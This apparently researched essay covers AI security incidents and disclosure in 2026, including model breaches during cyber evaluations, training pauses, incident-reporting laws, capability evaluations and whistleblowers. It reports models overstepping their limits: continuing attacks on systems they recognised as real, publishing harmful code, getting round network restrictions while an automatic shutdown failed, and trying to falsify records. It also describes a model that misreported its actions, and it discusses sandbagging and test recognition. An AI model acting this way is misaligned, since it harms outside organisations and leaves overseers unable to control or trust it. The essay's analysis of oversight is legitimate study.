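On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed involved such a breach. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

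All three incidents happened in tests set up with Irregular, an outside company that evaluates models' cyber capabilities. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised a real company's system and continued, reaching a database with several hundred rows of production data. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real but again concluded that it was in a simulation, and it published harmful code that ran on 15 outside systems. An internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic saw this as grounds for cautious optimism but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

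Meta's incident became public on 5 August. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) said that the news site The Information reported it first and Meta then confirmed it. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed Irregular for a misconfiguration that gave a model internet access, and said the model then exploited a weakness in an outside service. Meta promised a full retrospective but, according to the public radio station WUWM (2026), would not give more details about what the model had done.

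In September, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked, Google publicly confirmed for the first time that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, during another test by Irregular. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Google had informed the three companies and federal authorities. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* gives Google's two reasons for not telling the public: the breaches had done no harm, and Google did not regard them as misalignment because the model stopped when it recognised that the systems were real.

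Anthropic and Google thus had similar private evidence, but only Anthropic chose to publish its findings. In August, anyone who judged developers by their published incidents would have thought Google safer than Anthropic, even though that choice was the main difference between them.

### Whether OpenAI's disclosure prompted the reviews

Anthropic wrote that it had begun its review in response to OpenAI's incident and had looked for the same kind of failure. It started the review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all cyber evaluations that day when it found suspicious transcripts. By the next day it had identified all three incidents, though some of the evidence had been in its files for three months.

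This resembles what the theory predicts after a public signal, since a developer went back to private evidence that it had not been using. But Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular had known about the open connection, so its rivals' releases were not why it had left that evidence unused. It was also checking the security of its tests, not whether to release a model. The episode therefore doesn't show that Anthropic had been in a cascade, but it does show that a public disclosure can make a rival examine its own evidence within days, at least when the records already exist and the disclosure makes clear what to search for.

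Nobody has established that Meta's investigation was also a response to OpenAI. Osmonbekov describes Anthropic's review that way but mentions no such trigger for Meta's. According to Gulf News, Google learned of its breaches when Irregular told it in late July, so it may not have carried out its own review.

OpenAI's disclosure may have had an indirect effect by prompting Anthropic's review, which may in turn have led Irregular to check the tests it had run for other developers. Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July. In a statement that appears in Complex's *Google's Gemini AI Reportedly Hacked Three Companies During Security Tests*, Irregular said that it had notified all the relevant developers in late July. This sequence fits the dates but is only inferred from them. If it is right, much of the private evidence came to light because the developers shared a contractor,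 rather than because each decided to look again.

The shared contractor also affects how much weight the disclosures should carry. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, cautioned after Anthropic's announcement that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. ComplexDiscovery, a publication for legal and security professionals, argued in August that the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI were four distinct failures rather than repeats of the same escape. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents were distinct, since the models reached the internet in quite different ways. But Irregular told NPR that Meta's incident was of the same nature as Anthropic's. Google's also looks similar, because its fictional target shared a name with a real organisation, as did the target in one of Anthropic's cases. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party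 model testers* (2026) also linked OpenAI's breach to Irregular, although OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own internal evaluations.

The disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google therefore amount to almost a single event as evidence of careless testing. They are somewhat stronger evidence about the models, because the open connection explains how the models reached real systems but not why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising one. Another case weakens the excuse that the contractor was at fault. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Mythos 5 was again running without its usual cyber safeguards, so a developer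 could still argue that the released version was safe.

### More incidents in the autumn

OpenAI found more incidents as it continued to search its records after July. According to Engadget, one was a May breach of RubyGems, a software distribution service, that preceded the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had accessed websites of the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and that 53 images from ChatGPT users had ended up on image-hosting sites.

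In September, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed that OpenAI's agents had breached a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and accessed non-public files. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* reports that OpenAI took 84 days to notify the agency that runs the portal. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

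Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. According to accounts of her article, the total includes failed attempts and behaviour in tests designed to provoke it, and most of the incidents had caused no known harm. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents* notes that developers run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a low failure rate produces a large total. Some OpenAI staff reportedly still regarded the Hugging Face attack as a one-off, while other executives and researchers had limited confidence that they could prevent all such behaviour. The total alone would be of little use to a rival, which would also need to know how many runs the developers had examined and how many of the incidents were serious.

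### Pauses in training

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to deploy. In this stage of training, models practise tasks and receive rewards for success. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the pause lasted two weeks. On 26 August, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. The company now required monitoring of models' reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, it expected staff to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

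The new arrangements soon partly failed. On 20 September, a research model in training got round network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot outside OpenAI. According to Tom's Hardware, monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown did not work. The training run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. Detection had improved greatly since May and June, when OpenAI took weeks to grasp what its agents were doing, but its ability to stop them had improved less.

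OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October, after OpenAI had used teams of agents to look for ways out of its restricted systems and fixed the weaknesses they found. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that during the pause the company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release. On 22 October, METR and Redwood announced that a pilot review earlier in the year had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

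Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models after its July findings and briefly paused its own. It also stopped using some higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Axios reported that most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments still awaited manual review or better monitoring. On 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's latest model, to improve security and the model's alignment with human intentions. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* adds that he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. He presented it as part of a wider case for slowing down, not as a response to one incident.

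These decisions are evidence against the idea that developers ignore their own evidence. OpenAI twice stopped valuable work because of what it found in its own systems, even though its rivals could continue. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes OpenAI's claim that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI had a reason to stress this, since it was arguing for limits that would also bind its rivals, but pausing work on its best models almost certainly put it at some disadvantage.

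The pauses are weaker evidence about releases. A developer whose models attack outsiders during training has to stop the training whether or not the models would eventually be safe to release. And apart from Anthropic's first pause, which followed a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, none of these decisions clearly began with a rival's incident. They show developers responding to private signals rather than a public signal changing what everyone does.

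Incidents can also affect developers through their customers. The technology analyst Patrick Moorhead told Osmonbekov that the breaches had eroded trust in the leading models and that companies were giving security more weight when choosing suppliers. If he is right, a developer might hold back a model to protect its sales, even if its assessment of the risk hasn't changed.

### Who learns of an incident

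Laws that require developers to report incidents do not guarantee public signals, because most of the reports go to a regulator in confidence. Rivals never see these reports, so they cannot use them to reassess the risk.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires developers of the most capable models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The Act exempts these reports from California's public records law. From 2027, the office must publish an annual summary of anonymised and combined information. Developers could learn from this summary that incidents were becoming more common, but it would probably arrive too late, and with too little about causes, for them to check whether they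 had the same fault.

The Act's definition is also narrow. It covers theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control of a model, but only if they lead to death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

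The Hugging Face breach is not known to have injured anyone, so it would have to qualify under the provision on deception. METR's finding that agents tried to falsify their records could support that, but it is debatable whether the episode showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Anthropic's incidents fit the provision less well, because the company reported no attempt by Claude to deliberately escape its test environment or pursue a goal of its own.

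The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has shorter deadlines. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to send the EU's AI Office a first report on a serious incident within two to fifteen days of learning that their model was involved, depending on the harm (five days for a serious cybersecurity breach). They must then send updates and a final report. These reports also go to the authorities, and the code does not require companies to publish them. Regulators could warn other developers about a shared fault, and the warning would be a public signal if they issued it openly.

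Google told federal authorities and the three affected companies about its breaches, but its rivals had no public account of them until a newspaper asked.

Both sets of deadlines start only when a developer learns of the incident. Anthropic's earliest breaches went unnoticed from April until July, and a developer that never reads its test records may have nothing to report. A strict duty to report could discourage companies from looking for incidents. A duty to inform a regulator also would not necessarily prevent delays in telling the victim, such as the 84 days OpenAI took to notify the Australian agency.

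Companies' voluntary reports gave rivals the most detail in 2026, but publishing them also exposed the companies to scrutiny. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI the week it published its technical report. In August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter about Meta's incident that called for federal disclosure requirements covering evaluations of the most capable models. A shared requirement would remove some of the advantage of staying silent, provided the disclosures were made public.

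If a developer disclosed only that an incident had happened, rivals would still have to guess at its cause. METR has proposed independent investigations that would establish which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedies would work. These are largely the facts a rival needs to tell whether its own models might share the fault or the other company simply made a mistake. A full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder, so METR suggests that narrower ones could supply the basic facts sooner.

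## Published results of dangerous-capability evaluations

A developer can choose when to publish a test result, unlike news of an incident, and it usually announces its plans for the model at about the same time. If it publishes an alarming result and releases the model anyway, rivals see evidence of danger, but they also see that the company most familiar with that evidence considered the risk acceptable.

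In the worked example, a developer's release of its model can fully cancel the effect of a worrying evaluation result that it publishes. A worrying result that is right 70% of the time lowers the public belief from 0.845 to 0.70, which breaks the cascade. If the developer also has equally reliable private evidence about its safeguards, it would release the model only if that evidence was reassuring, so a release brings the public belief back to 0.845. If the release comes on the same day as the result, the cascade continues uninterrupted.

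If the developer publishes the same result and holds the model back, rivals can infer that its private evidence was also worrying. The public belief drops to 0.50, and the next developer relies only on its own tests. If an outside evaluator publishes the result before the developer decides whether to release, the public belief is 0.70.

An evaluation result can reopen the cascade despite a release if its likelihood ratio is 5.4 instead of 2.3, which means being right about 84.5% of the time. If the result is any stronger than that and the developer holds the model back, the cascade reverses.

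These figures assume that the developer acted on its evidence. If rivals think it would have released anyway to keep up with competitors, they learn nothing from the release, and the public belief should stay at 0.70. An alarming result may therefore have the least effect when it comes from a company known for caution, because rivals trust its decision to release more. But that decision mostly reflects the company's own safeguards, and a rival's safeguards may be worse.

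### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI faced an early version of this choice in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). At first it published only a much smaller version, because it feared people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or produce spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

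No developer had a safety framework then, and OpenAI's concern came more from reading the model's output than from measuring a dangerous capability. During the delay, OpenAI and its research partners studied how credible the text seemed to people and how well software could detect it. In August, before the delay ended, two recent graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a model of the same size, which they had trained themselves.

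Critics had dismissed the delay as publicity, and the lack of misuse in the months that followed seemed to prove them right. It was poor evidence about the full model, because hardly anyone had access to it for most of that time. Still, when a warning looks unnecessary in hindsight, people take the next one less seriously because they conclude that the company often warns about acceptable risks.

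### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but limited access to selected users because the model was so good at attacking computer systems. Epoch AI, a research group, describes an accompanying initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets no formal threshold for cyber capabilities, so the restriction was voluntary. Rivals could take that as a sign of real concern, although a company can also make a product look powerful by calling it dangerous.

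*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a separate check. In its main exercise, a model must complete 32 steps to take over a simulated company network, starting with exploration. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

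The simulated network was an easy target because it had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed to complete a second exercise, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI did not find this very reassuring, because the model got stuck in the ordinary computer systems before reaching the industrial ones.

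In May, AISI published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer Mythos Preview took over the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 took over the company network in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the earlier version of Mythos Preview in April.

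Ten attempts are too few to compare versions precisely. If two versions were equally capable, a gap as large as three successes versus six would appear by chance more than a third of the time. Mythos Preview's success at Cooling Tower is better evidence that it had improved, since no model had completed that exercise before.

The GPT-5.5 result gave other developers more reason to worry about their own models. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that cyber-attack skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. A developer making similar progress should therefore expect similar skills in its own models, whereas it could blame an incident at another company on that company's carelessness.

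OpenAI had launched GPT-5.5 for general use, while Anthropic was still restricting a model that had done equally well in April. Rivals could therefore follow either company's example when deciding whether to release a model with the same measured level of capability.

Sceptics took the GPT-5.5 launch as evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated. According to Epoch AI's account of their argument, GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet no catastrophe followed. AISI's May results weaken the first claim, because GPT-5.5 had matched the older version of Mythos Preview but not the newer one. The lack of a catastrophe is also weak evidence over such a short time. Even if a model had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would be about a 98% chance of none in its first two months.

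### The general release of Fable 5

In June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos but with added safeguards. It also released Mythos 5 that month, which Epoch AI found modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber tests. The capability that had worried Anthropic in April therefore remained, but the company had decided that its safeguards now made a general release acceptable. A government order against Fable 5 came the same month.

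In the cascade model, the two-month delay between the warning and the release preserves some of the warning's effect. An alarming result and a hold together lower the public belief to 0.50. If the developer later gets reassuring evidence about its safeguards and releases, the public belief rises only to 0.70, below the original 0.845, so the next developer still has reason to consult its own tests. The warning loses this effect if rivals think the new safeguards have made it obsolete.

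Rivals should judge Anthropic's safeguards separately from its capability tests. In August, Anthropic published its second Risk Report, covering February to July. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), written for security specialists, notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of the classifiers it uses to screen for dangerous use. The gap, which Anthropic had failed to notice for eleven months, concerned chemical and biological weapons, not cyberattacks. It led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk in that area, though only to "low". A rival that took Anthropic's releases during those months as proof that its safeguards worked would have been mistaken, and Anthropic didn't know about the gap either.

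### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI disclosed that it could not rule out that Astra had capabilities at the Critical threshold, a conclusion it had reached the day before. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes this conclusion to internal tests over the previous few days and expert assessments. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI also expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

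On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. This went well beyond AISI's finding about Mythos Preview, which concerned weakly defended networks, although OpenAI was reporting on its own model. Fortune (2026) noted that Astra was the first model at this level that OpenAI planned to release. The company began releasing it two days later.

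OpenAI's framework permits the release of a model rated Critical if its safeguards are strong enough. A rival therefore had to judge whether Astra was dangerous without its safeguards and whether the safeguards worked. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time. This made it harder for outsiders to know what standard the release had to meet.

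The terms of the release gave rivals some further evidence of how seriously OpenAI took the danger. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept the strongest cyber functions from most users. OpenAI also warned that its safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. People using ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, might have to review a flagged action, while software connected directly to the model would have its task stopped. A company that expects to annoy paying customers in this way probably takes the danger seriously, which rivals would have missed if they had noticed only that OpenAI released a Critical model.

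OpenAI had also left almost four weeks between its first warning and the release. A rival making its own decision in that period could see an alarming result and that OpenAI was holding back. From 3 September, the published result was similar, but OpenAI had gone ahead. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, cited the early evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face breach as grounds for stronger safeguards at every stage of training, a position consistent with the company's actions during those weeks.

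### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI, by contrast, confirmed on Monday 28 September that it would not release Astra's successor, which had fallen short of the company's safety standards in internal tests. The news came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. A CBS News headline quoted the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

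The tests measured the model's alignment with human intentions, not its capabilities. OpenAI was concerned with whether the model stayed within what users had authorised and whether it reported its actions accurately. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, explained that accurate reporting includes telling the user about actions the model could not complete. He thought both mattered more once a model had access to people's files and accounts. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly defined its terms.

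This is the clearest of the 2026 cases in which a developer published a worrying result and held the model back. In the cascade model, it should have lowered the public belief more than anything OpenAI disclosed about the original Astra. But OpenAI published its conclusion with very little data. Baronchelli noted that outsiders could not tell from what it published how likely the model was to cause harm, so a rival could not easily run the same test on its own model or compare scores.

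The hold may also have cost OpenAI less than it seems, because customers could still buy the original Astra, its best public model. A developer with nothing else to sell would lose more by shelving a model and would need stronger evidence before doing so. Rivals could reasonably conclude that OpenAI had found a real fault without concluding that they should withhold their own main products.

Barez welcomed the decision but argued that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. He also warned against simply training a model to do better on the tests it had failed, because the underlying problem could remain. If OpenAI later releases a corrected version, rivals will need evidence that the improvement extends to situations the tests did not cover.

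### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, was the most detailed outside assessment of the year. It examined how much Anthropic was speeding up its research by using its own models. This belongs with dangerous capabilities because models that help build more capable models could leave people less time to find and fix problems.

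METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate applies to well-specified, easily graded tasks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the main findings, including that scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

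*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval covers errors in each model's score but not the uncertainty from the choice of models. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic had also progressed rather slowly before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger than it was.

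METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from Anthropic increasing its training compute, the computing power used to train models, faster than before. It judged that by October AI accounted for most of the speed-up, roughly 80% by its subjective estimate. It saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times as it received more information.

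Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for their own productivity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them 12 times as productive. These figures came from informal Slack polls, and METR gave them little weight. Research may also speed up less than coding does, because staff may still have to wait for experiments to finish, and experiments can fail.

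Much of the evidence concerned unreleased models, three of which Anthropic had finished training between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz had already noted in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his discussion of the August report, that one of these, Model 2, scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. He suggested that Anthropic might have kept Model 2 internal because it suited only internal work, because it was too dangerous to release, or because Anthropic did not want to help others go faster. A rival could now see that Anthropic had not released Model 2, but without knowing why, it could not tell whether to treat this as a warning.

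METR's study could slow releases or speed them up. It suggests that the risks are growing faster than outsiders could see, which should make a careful developer less willing to rely on last year's experience. But it also shows other developers that Anthropic is moving quickly, which increases the pressure to keep up.

Anthropic's response does not show which effect was stronger, even for Anthropic itself. The company announced its November training delay less than four weeks after the study. But Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September, before METR had finished its work, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

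### What outside evaluators can see

From 12 August to 29 October, METR received Anthropic's benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements of computing power and algorithmic progress, staff surveys and internal analyses, and conducted about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics. According to Brinsa, METR did not request or receive access to test the unreleased models itself, so its conclusions depend on Anthropic's scores being right.

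Anthropic could also redact non-public information. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages and states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

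The argument is reasonable, but it leaves rivals with METR's conclusion and little way to check it against their own data. How much they change their minds depends on METR's reputation and what they already believed. Mowshowitz, who had expected the result, changed his forecasts only slightly, while others revised theirs a great deal.

Evaluators have had different access in other exercises. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw written reasoning. The companies' redactions removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report says otherwise. AISI received Mythos Preview before its launch and a newer version later, so it could run the model in an exercise it designed itself.

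Independent evaluators also face the two-signal problem. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, places the summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 under 22 September, the day Anthropic launched the model. Even if such a summary contained worrying findings, rivals would read it already knowing that the model had been released. An outside result can serve as a separate warning only if the evaluator publishes it early enough for other developers to consider it before they see what the model's owner has done.

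### How far to trust the results

Evaluators may not bring out everything a model can do, because elicitation, the process of getting a model to show its full ability, takes good software, time and computing power. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text they read and write) on its shorter cyber tasks so that it can compare models from different years. GPT-5.5 did not reliably solve one of the six longest tasks under this limit, but solved it every time when AISI removed the limit. In the network exercises, models could use up to 100 million tokens, and AISI expects they would have done better with more.

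Weak elicitation gives a rival reason to doubt a reassuring result but not an alarming one, which better elicitation would only make more alarming. The more serious objection to an alarming result is that the test was too easy, as AISI's tests on undefended networks were. AISI accepts this and is building exercises with monitoring and active defenders. It also needs harder exercises because the newest models solve nearly all of its shorter tasks, so it can no longer measure the differences between those models. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's best task-based tests of automated research have the same problem.

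Results also go out of date quickly. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the new trend. The difference between AISI's April and May results suggests that a test of an early version may understate the capabilities of the version the developer eventually releases. AISI concludes that estimates can change noticeably without a new model launch.

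A model that recognises a test could distort the result by hiding an ability or by behaving better than it would in real use. METR looked for this when it assessed GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI system reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also caught many cases of cheating, which can make a model look more capable than it is. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions made METR more confident that the measurements were not misleading.

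This reply works only while evaluators can read a model's reasoning and that reasoning reflects what the model is doing. METR expected the approach to need considerable further work as models improved. If a developer shows evaluators only final answers, rivals have much less reason to trust a reassuring result.

Test recognition affects alignment results less predictably. If GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority even when it recognised a test, it might behave worse in ordinary use. But a model that treats its situation as simulated might also overstep in ways it otherwise would not, as Mythos 5 may have done in Anthropic's summer incidents. A failed alignment test is therefore good evidence that a model has a fault, but weaker evidence of how often users would encounter it.

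Selective publication is the hardest of these problems for a rival to correct, because the rival cannot see what was left out. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version, which Brinsa quotes from METR's account, Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. Both statements may have been defensible, but the public one would have left readers less worried.

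The difference mattered for Anthropic's own safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but judged that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised a report on where Anthropic stood relative to its policy.

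Outside reviews can correct some of this. METR (2026) read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly. When METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic report in May, it expected the company to revise the public text as the two had discussed. Rivals saw the result only because Anthropic had agreed to the review.

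METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, but it does accept access and free model use from them. This gives it some reason to stay on good terms with the companies it assesses. Its criticism of Anthropic in November suggests that this hasn't stopped it from speaking openly, though outsiders can't know which developers have refused it access.

Developers may also publish alarming results to show customers that their product is powerful, or to persuade governments to regulate the whole industry. A rival should give more weight to these results when the developer acts on them at its own expense, such as by shelving the model or restricting sales, than when they accompany a launch.

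In his November essay, Amodei called for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, and for evaluators with "employee-like access" inside companies. Better access would help evaluators reach sound conclusions. Rivals could use those conclusions only if evaluators also had the right to publish enough of their evidence before the release, without waiting for the developer's consent.

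## Warnings from whistleblowers and staff

Outside evaluators need a developer's consent for much of what they see and publish. Employees see more, and a few eventually speak without permission. Rivals cannot know from a release alone whether the model's test results were good or bad, but an insider can tell them.

In the worked example, if an employee of the third developer revealed its worrying test results, the public belief would fall from 0.845 to 0.70 and the cascade would break.

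The effect is larger if the employee works for the second developer, because rivals had counted its release as a reassuring result. Suppose she shows that its tests were worrying and that managers overrode them to keep up with a competitor. Rivals must then replace a reassuring result with a worrying one, so the public belief falls to 0.50. They may also begin to doubt the first developer. If they stop treating its release as evidence, the public belief falls to 0.30.

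Most insiders who go public offer a judgement, for instance that their company is reckless, rather than revealing a test result or a decision to ignore one. Their judgement is some evidence, since they formed it partly from things outsiders haven't seen. But rivals can't check it or tell how much of it comes from news they have already read.

### Who hears the warning

An insider's managers may already know everything in the warning and have decided to go ahead anyway, in which case they learn only how strongly their staff feel. But managers don't always know. At OpenAI, a clear internal warning before the Hugging Face breach might have done more good than any later public one, because the leaders who needed the information didn't have it.

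Rival developers are the most important audience for a disclosure that could break a cascade, and they need detail. They can look for the same behaviour in their own models if an employee describes what a model did in a test and how the company trained it, but if she describes only bad management, they can reasonably conclude that the problem is confined to her company.

Voters, customers and politicians mostly can't assess the technical detail, so they pay more attention to who is speaking and what that person gave up. They can still affect releases by demanding new laws or buying from someone else, even if no developer changes its view of the risk.

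### Why cost makes a warning more credible

People who lose money or a career by speaking out are probably sincere, because someone with only a minor grievance would not accept that loss. Suppose an employee's judgement about the risk is right 70% of the time, like the tests in the worked example. If speaking out carried no penalty, everyone who thought the risk was unacceptable would do it, and so would half of the others, who dislike their managers or want attention. Rivals would then hear a warning 85% of the time if the risk is unacceptable and 65% of the time if it is acceptable, a likelihood ratio of only 1.3.

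Now suppose the personal consequences of speaking out are so serious that only a third of the people who believe the warning do it, and nobody else does. Warnings become much rarer, at 23% and 10%, but the likelihood ratio rises to 2.3, which is just enough to reopen the cascade.

An employee who gives up a lot to give a warning shows that she means what she says, but she may still be wrong. This limits how strong her warning can be as evidence, however much she gives up. Leaked documents such as test reports don't have this limit, because rivals can judge them for themselves and find them just as convincing when the leaker gave up nothing.

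If an employee can speak out without personal consequences, rivals can take her silence as a fairly good sign that the risk is acceptable. If the consequences would be serious, she would probably stay silent either way (77% of the time if the risk is unacceptable, 90% if it is acceptable), so rivals can infer very little from her silence.

An anonymous warning is less valuable because its source risks less and outsiders can't tell whether she was in a position to know. They also can't tell whether five unnamed sources saw five different tests or all heard about the same one. Confidentiality agreements can weaken a warning by forcing an employee to leave out the most convincing facts, so someone with strong evidence may publish what reads like a vague opinion.

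In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI attributed the dismissal to sexual discrimination against a male employee and denied any link to her objections. She denies the accusation. Outsiders and other staff who are thinking of objecting have no good way to determine why she was dismissed.

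### The disputes of 2024

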